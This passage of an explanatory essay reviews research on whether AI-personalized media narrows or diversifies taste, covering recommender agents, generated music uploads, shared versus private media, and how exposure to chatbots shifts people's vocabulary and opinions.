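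A music service should do better than these twins because it can record how a person reacts to music, whereas the twins had to predict answers in one area from data about other areas. When Ahn and colleagues used people's earlier answers to the same questions, they recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific differences, compared with about 10% for the language model. A simple regression also extracted two to three times as much from the personal records as the language model did, but it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question, which is roughly the advantage a recommender has.

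Giving a model more of a person's writing may not restore the differences. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes tests in which models inferred people's personalities from their writing. In many set-ups, the estimates stayed close to the population average or to the models' built-in defaults. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

### When an agent does the choosing

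Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested how leaving choices to an AI agent affects their variety. Their first study used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, GPT-4o made 50 choices between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalized one had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their status updates. Both agents' choices were compared with random picks from the same pairs.

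Matz and colleagues measured distinctiveness as the inverse of the chosen pages' popularity, and topical diversity as the entropy of their categories. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and the personalized agent reduced it by only 0.08. Topical diversity fell by 0.21 with the generic agent and by 0.31 with the personalized one. Compared with the generic agent, personalization made choices less mainstream but narrowed each person's range more.

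These effects are small, and because they were measured against a random baseline, they don't show that the agents chose differently from how the users would have. But the personalized agent did narrow people's range by repeatedly picking the pages that looked most typical of them. It did this without misjudging what they liked, since every option was a page the user had chosen to follow.

The second study compared agents' choices with people's. Each of 348 participants picked 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, then did the same for books and podcasts. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, picked the same number from the same catalogues, either with no information about the person or with a summary of their ChatGPT history. Matz and colleagues also tried giving agents the person's own picks in a medium and having them choose more, and having agents pick items one at a time instead of all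 at once. They added a second measure of variety, psychological diversity, which in this study was the average distance between the embeddings of the items' descriptions.

| What the agent had | How it picked | Distinctiveness | Psychological diversity | Topical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Nothing about the person | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.15 | −0.80 |
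| Summary of ChatGPT history | All at once | +0.74 | −0.18 | −0.02* |
| Summary of ChatGPT history | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| The person's own picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.04* |
| The person's own picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.04 | −1.58 |
| Summary and own picks | All at once | +0.69 | +0.03* | −0.02* |
| Summary and own picks | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.65 | −0.83 |

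(Figures are Cohen's d compared with the participants' own choices. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be chance.)

When the agent had no information about a person, it picked works that were far more popular than the ones people picked themselves, though its list for each person was somewhat more varied. When it had a summary of the person's chats, it picked works that were less popular than the person's own picks, with slightly less varied descriptions and about the same spread of categories. Personalization had a similar effect in the Spotify podcast experiment, where it narrowed each person's choices and spread the audience over more podcasts.

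Picking one item at a time reduced variety for every agent, most of all for the one that worked only from the person's own picks. That agent added each new selection to its record of what the person liked, so an early run of thrillers became evidence for more thrillers, without any new input from the person. The agents that couldn't see the person's picks took their top choice each time with no list of earlier selections to balance it against, whereas an agent that writes out twelve titles together can mix them.

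Matz and colleagues conclude that distinctiveness and diversity both fall further when an agent picks works one at a time, and when it relies on data from the same medium. Their results largely support this for diversity but are mixed for distinctiveness. The agent that had only the person's picks chose less popular works when it picked one at a time than when it picked all at once.

The study's "distinctiveness" score is based on the popularity of the works, not the distance between people's lists, so it can't support Matz and colleagues' claim that personalization helped people remain distinct from one another. If an agent recommended the same twelve obscure films to everyone, all the lists would score as highly distinctive even though they were identical. The generic agent's lists must have been very similar, since every participant's agent had the same instructions and catalogue, but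 the score doesn't show how much the personalized agents' lists differed from one another.

The gain of 0.74 may not reflect anyone's unusual taste either. People tend to choose works they have heard of, while random picks from these catalogues were far less popular (d = 0.98), partly because the catalogues deliberately included obscure titles. The personalized agent's picks were nearly as obscure as random ones. People who made more unusual choices were also generally no more likely to get unusual picks from their agents. The clearest exception was the agent that saw a person's own picks and made all its choices at once, so data from the same medium seems to improve the fit even though it can narrow the range.

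Delegation seems to matter more than personalization alone. Some participants saw the catalogue in an order ChatGPT personalized for them, and their choices were about as varied as those of people who saw a random order.

### From choosing works to generating them

The agents could only choose among works that already existed. This unfairly favors personalization in one way, because the 150 films were varied, whereas a generator has to produce any variety itself. But it also puts personalization at a disadvantage, since the catalogue might contain nothing that suits a person well.

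A small test in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) shows that generated images can settle into a style for each user. Software repeatedly rewrote an image prompt to raise a model's prediction of how much a particular user would like the result. Two separate runs for the same user added similar elements. Both runs added a weathered concrete wall and a mystical forest for one user, low camera angles and vivid colours for another, and warm golden light for a third.

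The styles differed between users, as personalization is supposed to ensure. But convergence of this kind also limits what each user sees. Someone who likes concrete walls and forests presumably likes other things too, and a system that searches for the highest predicted score has no reason to offer them. (The image generator also started from the same random seed in both runs, which may have made the results more alike.)

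Stored preferences can interfere with unrelated requests. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for a gift for a cat, but the model's suggestions drift towards party supplies because it has stored the user's preferences about lively reunions. More capable models made such errors more often in the paper's tests, possibly because they rely more on everything in the prompt. Similarly, a parent whose child once loved a story about a tractor could get tractors in stories meant to be about the sea.

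It isn't clear how common this is in real use. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, points out that earlier tests mostly used invented histories and often put the preferences directly into the prompt. Real memory systems have to find the relevant notes first, so they may miss some preferences and overuse others.

### Does tailored help counter sameness?

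Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl make the strongest claim in favour of personalization in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025). They asked 331 people with some experience in design, marketing or product work to use GPT-4o to write a short marketing campaign for an invented company that sells lab-grown meat. One group used a generic version. A second used a version with a profile of the user, based on psychological tests and an AI-led interview about their working style. A third unknowingly used a version with somebody else's profile. The researchers also had the AI produce 100 campaigns on its own.

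Each campaign's creativity score measured how far its main themes were from those of the average campaign, so a higher score means less sameness. GPT-4o first reduced each campaign to short phrases, which should keep length and wording from distorting the comparison.

| Who made the campaign | Creativity score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 | 26.8 to 36.7 |
| Person with generic AI | 53.7 | 48.2 to 59.2 |
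| Person with AI that had their own profile | 52.3 | 46.8 to 57.8 |
| Person with AI that had another person's profile | 56.5 | 51.0 to 62.1 |

On average, tailoring did not make the campaigns detectably less alike. The generic group scored 1.4 points higher than the personalized group, a difference well within the margin of error. Kelley and colleagues base their claim that personalization counters homogenization on the top third of campaigns by quality, where a user profile raised the creativity score by 20.5 points.

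That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kelley and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, but campaigns reached the top third by quality. Personalization improved quality, so it changed which campaigns reached the top third, and the tailored and generic campaigns there may come from different kinds of writers. Since the overall averages were nearly equal, the tailored campaigns outside the top third were presumably closer to the norm than the generic ones. The finding might still be real, but confirming it would take a new experiment designed to test it.

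Somebody else's profile worked about as well as the user's own, raising creativity by 15.5 points in the top third. If the effect is real, it may come from adding almost any specific information to the prompt, which shifts the output away from the default even if the information doesn't fit the user. That would make the output more varied without matching it to each person's taste, much like the fine-tuned twins. The experiment provides better evidence that a personal profile improves quality. The personalized group's campaigns scored 0.59 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the result held with other AI judges.

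Involving a person at all made a much bigger difference. Campaigns that people wrote with the generic AI scored about 22 points higher for creativity than those the AI wrote alone. This agrees with Hosanagar and Ahn's finding that stories were least varied when students only approved or rejected what ChatGPT wrote. Works seem to reflect their users more when users make decisions along the way than when the system relies on a profile of them. Personalized media might therefore be most alike when they're most convenient, with the system making a song or video before the user asks for anything.

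Users may not be able to tell how much a system has adapted to them. About 90% of the people whose AI had a profile (their own or someone else's) thought it was tailored to them, but so did 72% of those with the generic version. The campaign was also an unusual test of personal expression, since everyone wrote for the same company and the profiles described personality and working style rather than taste. A system writing a story about a child's own pets and favourite places would have more personal material to use.

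### A different default for each provider

With several providers, there are several defaults. The earlier formula becomes

x_i = (1 − w)m_k + w·t_i,

where m_k is the default of provider k, the one that person i uses. Suppose that provider A's default tempo is 100, provider B's is 140, and w is again 0.5:

| Listener's favourite tempo | Song from A | Song from B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 110 |
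| 120 | 110 | 130 |
| 160 | 130 | 150 |

Listeners cluster around their own provider's default, so two people who both like 120 get different songs if they use different providers. If people choose the provider that suits them better, more of the difference between them survives. The listeners who like 80 and 160 would get 90 and 150, a gap of 60 instead of the 40 they would have with a single provider. If each ended up with the other provider, perhaps because it came with their phone, the gap would be only 20. The clusters would be obvious only if the defaults were far apart compared with the remaining differences between people.

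There is good evidence that text models have different defaults. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences lay mostly in word choice but persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarized the texts, so some of them must be in the content.

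Such differences don't require different training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on the same data and could still tell their outputs apart. Even changing the random numbers used in training could be enough to make the outputs distinguishable. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, report that recognizable traces remain in models trained to imitate another model and in lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model, although paraphrasing the text makes them fainter.

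This is compatible with the finding of Jiang and colleagues that models from different companies give similar answers, because outputs can be similar and still be easy to tell apart. A classifier can rely on a small but consistent difference, such as a few habitual words. Even when nearly every model calls time a river, one may reliably favour a phrase that the others seldom use.

So the clusters probably exist but lie close together, at least for text. In the formula, the defaults m_k differ by much less than people's tastes do, so several providers add little to the variance. Someone who switches providers may notice a new writing style before any new ideas. Music and video models could have defaults that are further apart, but these studies of how recognizable a model is all concern text.

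## Do people want media made only for them?

A model that tailors songs to each listener can change shared culture only if people choose those songs over ones that others know. Quillette's *AI and the End of Common Culture* argues that they will, citing the shrinking audiences for television finales. The last episode of the American comedy *MASH* drew 106 million viewers in 1983, the *Seinfeld* finale drew 76 million in 1998, and the finale of *The Big Bang Theory* drew 18 million in 2019. The essay attributes the decline mainly to technology that makes works cheaper to produce and distribute, and predicts that AI will complete the process by making creation free, resulting in "cultural niches of one."

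The full argument has four steps:

1. People share a culture because works are expensive, so producers make only those that can attract a large audience.
2. AI brings the cost of making a work close to zero.
3. People would rather have a work that fits their own taste than one that other people know.
4. So each person ends up with works of their own.

The essay defends the claims about cost but largely assumes that people prefer media that fits their tastes more closely, and the conclusion depends on both. If people want to watch what their friends are watching, they will do so however cheap the alternatives are.

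### Cheap works can still have large audiences

The reasoning about cost is a break-even calculation. If a work costs C to make and earns r from each customer, it needs an audience of at least

N = C / r.

In the essay's example, software that costs $10 million to develop needs a million customers paying $10 each. If the cost falls tenfold, it needs only 100,000. As the cost approaches zero, one customer is enough.

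But N is a minimum. Lower costs let producers survive with small audiences, but don't prevent anyone from having a large one. The songs in Music Lab were all free, and some still became hits. Releasing a song online has cost very little for years, and 86% of the 184 million tracks streamed in 2023 got 1,000 plays or fewer. Yet Taylor Swift's three most recent albums each filled the top ten of the Billboard singles chart, as Schrecker points out in *Why is pop culture dying?*, an essay from December 2026.

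The television figures do suggest that people spread out when they have more to choose from. American viewers had three channels in the 1950s and have hundreds now. But the figures cover only a few finales and may leave out people who streamed the episodes later. An audience of 18 million is also still far larger than the audience of one for media made for a single person.

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take more than six months to play. Nobody has time to sample more than a tiny part of them, so people rely on friends, charts and recommender systems, all of which can send many listeners to the same song. More public AI music therefore doesn't create audiences of one. That would require people to ask for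 new songs instead of looking through a catalogue.

### The cost of a private video

Generating a story costs very little. Songs must be cheap to generate too, since people upload so many that almost nobody plays. Video is more expensive. OpenAI announced Sora, an app for generating and sharing short videos, on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*) and closed it on 26 April 2026 (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

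A spokesperson mentioned growing demand for computing power when explaining OpenAI's decision to shut down its Sora video app. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app was losing popularity. *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다* (송, 2026), a Korean article on failed AI products, attributes the shutdown to high running costs and trouble keeping users.

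The cost of generating a video for one person can't be spread across other viewers. Suppose a clip costs 20 cents to generate and each viewing brings in one cent of advertising. If one person watches it once, the clip loses 19 cents, but if 100 people do, it makes 80 cents. Kuaishou spreads the cost by reusing finished advertisements. Subscription revenue or cheaper computing could make single-viewer video profitable, but for now the claim that generation is nearly free holds much better for text and music than for video.

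OpenAI may revive Sora to help make films for large audiences. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes talks in October about letting a start-up adapt the model for professional film-makers. The start-up's founders include Jeffrey Katzenberg, a Hollywood executive, and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The two sides had not announced a deal.

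### How much better would a private work fit?

The appeal of a private song also depends on how much better it is than the best existing one. Suppose listeners differ only in the tempo they like, and a catalogue of n songs covers the range evenly. The average listener is then 1/(4n) of the range away from the nearest song. With 1,000 songs, that is 0.025% of the range, which nobody would notice.

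Real tastes involve many features at once, so expanding a catalogue helps less than it would if taste depended on a single feature. With d independent features and n songs, the distance from a listener's ideal to the nearest song shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d). With ten features, a catalogue ten times as large brings the nearest song only about 21% closer. People who like unusual combinations may therefore find nothing quite right even in a huge catalogue, and they have the most to gain from generation.

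People benefit from media made only for them if the model can predict what they like, but digital twins captured little of what sets people apart. Kuaishou's generated advertisements earned only slightly more than existing ones. If revenue reflects how well a work suits its viewer, a made-to-order work may not be a much better fit, and the viewer also loses something when nobody else knows the work.

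### What other people add to a work

Friends who have seen the same series can talk about it, but someone who watches a private one has to explain it first. Fans build on one another's interest in a work with theories, costumes and stories of their own. Strangers learn something about a person from a band T-shirt only if they recognize the band. Before spending two hours on a known film, people can also read reviews or ask a friend, but nobody has reviewed a film that a model generated a minute ago, so the viewer has to trust the model.

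AI characters can have fandoms too. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) describes Neuro-sama, an AI-generated streamer with an anime-style avatar. Viewers all watch the same performance, and they pay to influence what the character does next. For a while, Neuro-sama had the most popular channel on the streaming site Twitch, with 165,268 paying subscribers.

Kommers and Holtzman argue that entertainment at its best is "a communal resource for meaning-making." Stories give people templates for making sense of their experiences and examples of how to act. They call works that do this "thick entertainment," after the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description," the idea that nobody can explain what a symbol means without describing its social context. A swastika, for instance, means something very different in a Hindu temple than in Germany. If the same is true of stories,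 part of a story's meaning comes from the other people who know it, and tailoring the story to one viewer's taste can't supply that part.

People also value works that challenge their audience or leave room for interpretation. Kommers and Holtzman give the example of *Adolescence*, a drama about a family whose 13-year-old son is accused of murder, which was one of the most-viewed Netflix shows of 2025. A generator that learns from clicks might never offer anything like it to someone who usually watches comedies. Views and likes record what people enjoy in the moment, and Kommers and Holtzman want measures that also capture what people think of a work later.

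This argument is stronger on what people could lose than on what they will choose. Kommers and Holtzman don't settle on one definition of thickness, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet measure meaning at scale. A private story might well be thick in some respects, for example if it helped a child cope with moving house. People often pick what they'll enjoy tonight over what they'll value next year, so shared stories could be very valuable and still lose viewers.

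### Weighing fit against friends

A simple model shows when each kind of work wins. Give every option the value

V = f + s·k,

where f is how well the work fits the viewer's taste, k is the number of friends who know it, and s is how much each of those friends adds. Say a private story has a fit of 9 out of 10. A popular series has a fit of only 6, but gains half a point for each friend who follows it. The series wins if more than six friends do.

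There may also be a middle option, a personalized version of a shared work. Shapiro (2026), in *Infinite Content*, expects media to become "fluid," meaning that a viewer could change a work's plot, characters, format or length, perhaps to fill a spare 12 minutes. Suppose a personalized version of the series has a fit of 8, and each friend who follows the original adds a quarter of a point, since the viewer can discuss the characters with them but not the whole plot.

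| Friends who follow the series | Private story | Personalized version | Original series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.5 | 11 |

The private story is best for someone with two friends who follow the series, the personalized version for someone with six, and the original for someone with ten. Shapiro thinks many people may want the canonical version most of the time, even when they can change it.

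One person's choice also affects what the series is worth to everyone else. Suppose eleven friends can choose only between the original series and private stories. Private stories are worth 9 to each of them, and the series is worth 11 to each if they all follow it. If five try private stories and stay with them, each of the other six has only five friends who still follow the series. Its value to them falls to 8.5, so they switch too. Everyone ends up with 9 instead of 11, even though the last six each made a sensible choice.

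People can have both shared and personalized media. One or two shared series might give them enough to talk about, leaving private works to fill other hours, such as a commute. The biggest hits would then survive. The works most at risk would be those with middling audiences, because they are too obscure to talk about and suit each person less well than something made to order.

### Who sees AI-generated media?

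Many of the best-known AI media products are built around sharing. Sora was meant to compete with TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for the attention of people who watch short videos, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Its closure is therefore weak evidence about demand for private media.

Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a similar feed, where people can create videos or remix ones they come across. Posts are public, and according to a Meta help page, creators get a notification when somebody shares a remix of their work. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* notes that Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in early 2026 but gave no exact usage figures. Meta did report that people generated three times as much content in its Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you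 want to scroll through an endless feed* points out that this comparison is misleading because Vibes had only existed since September.

Newer products can make media more personal and still let people share it. Muse Image, which Meta introduced in July 2026, makes pictures of users and people they know, which they can share on Instagram and WhatsApp (Diaz, 2026, *Meta AI's Muse Image is all about you*). Pocket, another Meta app, turns prompts into small interactive posts (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta launched Pocket in the US*). A picture of someone's friends in a silly scene may interest only a dozen people, but they can all enjoy the same picture.

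Other companies have used personalization to extend works that people already share. Before Sora closed, Disney agreed to let fans generate videos with its characters and planned to show a selection on its streaming service. Kommers and Holtzman cite the BBC, which has been trying out AI-generated match summaries for five English football clubs. Each summary is for one club's fans, a much narrower audience than the general public but still many people.

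Conversations with AI characters come closer to media for one person. Character.AI let people chat with famous, fictional or invented characters. Kommers and Holtzman cite an August 2025 estimate that it had 20 to 28 million monthly users, about 53% of them under 25. The company has since filed for bankruptcy, 송 reports. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 73% had used AI companions of this general kind. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was that they are entertaining.

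No two of these conversations are the same, but many people talk to the same characters. Guy Best Friend, a character on Character.AI, had 95 million interactions. Video game players have long talked to each other about games, even though they rarely have identical experiences of them. So people who use personal media heavily may still have something in common, at least if they start from the same characters or worlds.

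Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's own documents into a podcast, so its users start from less shared material. There doesn't seem to be a good count of the podcasts, songs and stories that people generate and keep to themselves. Judging by the products with published figures, private use is common in chat, while most of the visible music and video is made for wider distribution.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

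Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music, and they cover uploads to a public catalogue. Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 and more than 50,000 a day that November (Deezer, 2025). The number reached almost 75,000 a day in April 2026, or 44% of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). It is now nearly 90,000 a day, which is more than half of uploads on peak days.

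Listening hasn't kept pace, and AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload songs and fake the plays to collect royalties, so many of these songs seem to have been made without any listener in mind. If the 85% rate still holds, real people playing AI tracks account for only 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

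Low listening to AI music on Deezer doesn't prove low demand. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives as the reason for their small share of listening. On Spotify, AI bands draw millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Kommers and Holtzman mention an AI-generated country song that topped a Billboard chart. These successes come from many people playing the same AI songs. Deezer can count only what people upload, so its figures don't show how many songs listeners make for themselves elsewhere.

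Many listeners say they want to know when a song comes from AI. In an October 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out. Yet 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, one person in eight would have passed by guessing randomly, so these particular songs probably misled people. Three songs are also weak evidence about AI music in general.

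People who can't hear a difference may still care about it, which suggests they want more from a song than a sound they like. Some of this concern is about fairness, since 73% of respondents thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material without clear approval from the original artist. However, people can say they care in a survey without having to act on it, and Deezer benefits from demand for labels because it sells its detection software to other companies.

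Deezer has labelled AI music since June 2025 and plans by the end of 2026 to add a switch that removes it from search results. The number of people who use the switch may be a better test of how far listeners act on what they told Ipsos. Other companies have already gone further. Bandcamp, an online music shop, banned AI music in January 2026, according to *Dream machine*.

### A popular culture that was already stuck

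Schrecker has a different explanation for what is wrong with popular culture, and it doesn't depend on AI. In this account, people still share a culture, but much of it is twenty years old. The five highest-grossing films of 2025 all came from existing franchises. The bestselling novel was a new instalment of *The Hunger Games*, a series that began in 2008, and the show adults streamed most was *Grey's Anatomy*, which started in 2005.

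Schrecker's explanation is that the internet has made entertainment almost free, so people pay less for it, and studios, labels and publishers can no longer afford to lose money on unknown artists. They put their money into sequels instead. Audiences tire of the sequels and go back to older works, which makes new works even riskier. Schrecker's main example is publishing for teenagers. By 2013, every major publisher had a teen imprint, hoping to find the next *Twilight*. In the 2020s, several of the biggest closed theirs within a fifteen-month period.

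The Quillette essay and Schrecker both start from cheap distribution but reach nearly opposite conclusions. The Quillette essay argues that low costs let producers serve ever smaller groups, while Schrecker argues that low prices push them towards safe works meant for everyone. Both may be right, but about different producers. Someone who uploads a song from a bedroom may be satisfied with 100 listeners, but a studio that has spent $200 million on a film needs a mass audience. The evidence for the two views is also compatible, since finale ratings measure the size of the biggest audiences and a list of sequels measures the originality of the biggest works, and both could easily decline at the same time.

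Both trends began well before generative media. If the top films of 2030 are all sequels, or if no TV finale draws ten million viewers, that alone won't be evidence that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to show a change from the earlier trend, or compare people who use personalized media with similar people who don't.

AI could push Schrecker's mechanism in either direction. If AI makes films cheaper to produce, a studio loses less when an original idea fails and can try more of them. But if people spend their evenings on free private stories, the studio has even less money to risk. Cheaper production also doesn't help a new work get noticed, which is harder in a catalogue that gains 90,000 AI songs a day.

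## Does exposure to generated media change what people like?

Someone might listen to generated folk songs for a year only because the app opens on them, without their taste changing. A change in what people consume can end when a company redesigns its app, but a change in taste would also affect what they choose on other services and what they ask a model for next.

### Telling a new taste from a new menu

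Researchers can test for a change in taste by having people rate works before and after exposure. They can also take the system away to see whether people return to their old choices, or let them choose freely later from a catalogue the system doesn't control. Each method can mislead when used alone.

Studies that compare people's ratings before and after exposure to generated media need a comparison group, because taste also changes without it. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) suggests that people's aesthetic judgements fluctuate so much that an AI system may predict someone's ratings on a given day better than that person could later. Taste also changes with age. Jönköping University's *Our favourite songs don't disappear* (2025) describes 15 years of listening data in which most people explored widely until about 40 and then became more nostalgic.

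A system can keep affecting what people see after it is removed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. One reason was that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Similarly, a playlist saved during a music trial could keep affecting what people listen to after the trial ends.

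When users' behaviour changes, the recommender may have changed as well as their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform's recommender appears to have learned from users' reactions to a temporary campaign. It then showed them different content, and engagement rose after the campaign had ended. Behaviour data alone might have suggested that the users' tastes had changed.

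In *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* (2020), 19 people received unfamiliar songs through Spotify up to three times over six weeks. The more often they had received a song, the more likely they were to have returned to it on their own a month later. This could mean that they had come to like the song more, or only that they remembered it.

A change in taste is hard to define. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested its methods on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, and it warns against assuming that those preferences are fixed. In practice, a lasting change in taste has to mean that people rate or choose differently among the same options, and that this difference persists long after the exposure stops.

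### Familiarity and boredom

One way exposure can change what people like is the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it several times, even without gaining anything from it. According to a short review in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, repetition generally makes faces more attractive and makes young children fonder of fruit and vegetables. A common explanation is that familiar things are easier to process, and people experience that ease as liking.

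The effect has been less consistent for art. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, people preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to ones they had never heard, but hearing a melody two or eight times made no clear difference. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no exposure effect for painted portraits in a test with 24 people.

Too much repetition can also make people like something less. *Headlines win elections*, a study of exposure to political news, summarizes earlier research as showing that liking rises reliably at about 10 presentations, but that the effect reverses for some kinds of stimulus, especially at 30 or more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes the standard account, in which people enjoy familiarity at first and then get bored, probably sooner with simple things. *When twice is better than once* found that repetition increased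 liking only when other items appeared between the repetitions.

Most of these studies repeat a single face or tune, whereas a generator can make a new song every time and repeat only the style. *Changing the Tune* is closer to that case. It found that people liked music expressing one emotion less as they heard more of it, from one piece up to eight, while their liking for music with the contrasting emotion showed no such decline. An evening of similar generated songs might therefore make a listener like the style less. One such song a day could have the opposite effect if spacing works for styles as it does for single items, but that is a guess.

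People could keep listening out of habit, opening the same app on the same commute, without any change in what they like. The evidence that a system's settings create lasting habits is thin. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, had over 300 Spotify users explore a genre of their choice in four sessions over six weeks. Some began with a playlist close to their own taste and others with one more typical of the genre. The starting playlist influenced the settings they chose in the second session, but this effect faded afterward.

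Participants' most-played tracks moved somewhat closer to the genre. However, they had picked the genre themselves, so some were probably already starting to listen to it more, and plays of the study's own playlists may have counted towards the result.

### An hour of electronic music

Exposure can also change what people consider normal. Someone who hears mostly generated jazz may come to expect jazz to sound like that, whether or not they like it more. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a comparable change in perception. After working with a biased AI, people became more biased in judging whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy.

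The study closest to a full test of musical taste used existing recordings. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people in southern Europe who didn't know much electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, they received a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half heard 20 electronic genres, and half heard only trance. Everyone answered the same questions again four weeks after the mixes stopped.

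Openness to electronic music had risen slightly by the end of the mixes. On a scale where 0.5 means no effect, the estimate was only 0.54 then and 0.52 a month later. The rise was no longer statistically significant by the second measurement, but that doesn't mean it had disappeared. Every group heard some electronic music, so it is unclear whether the mixes caused the rise at all.

Beliefs about the genre changed more. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. Only about half disagreed after hearing the mixes and again a month later, while the trance group hardly changed. Porcaro and colleagues tested a dozen or more such beliefs, so one difference of this size could be due to chance. But people could plausibly remember what they had learned about a genre without becoming much fonder of it.

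The mixes totaled one hour of music, about as much as the participants ordinarily heard in a day. Someone who used a music generator daily would hear hundreds of times that much in a year.

### A machine's words in people's mouths

Word choice is easier to track than taste, and it shows that people can pick up a model's habits without meaning to. Unscripted speech largely rules out copying, whereas "delve" could become more common in essays simply because writers paste in text from ChatGPT. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed spontaneous conversation in 824,634 podcast episodes, and its current version runs to April 2026.

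Researchers compared the frequency of each word that ChatGPT favours with that of a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

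Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below it in a sample from all categories. By then, the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common, but people kept using chatbots throughout, so this doesn't show that the effect outlasts exposure.

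Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup." After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose the word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 3% of the players had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. This is good evidence that people pick up wording without noticing, but a three-minute delay is much too short to show that the wording becomes part of how they speak.

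Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested for effects after a longer delay. They gave 31 students ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, while 30 others worked alone. The ChatGPT group did better only while it had the tool. But when the students listed uses for a sponge a month later, without AI, the former ChatGPT group's ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. The two groups had been equal at the start. In groups this small, a few people with similar ideas can shift the average. The result also concerns what people make rather than what they like.

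### Opinions after writing with AI

Research on opinions has gone further than research on taste in testing whether AI influence outlasts the interaction. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested text on only one side, and a survey after the task found that their own opinions had shifted towards that side.

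*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two further experiments on topics including the death penalty and standardized testing. Most of the 2,582 participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased. The work was published in a journal in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. All these experiments surveyed people right after they finished writing, so they can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

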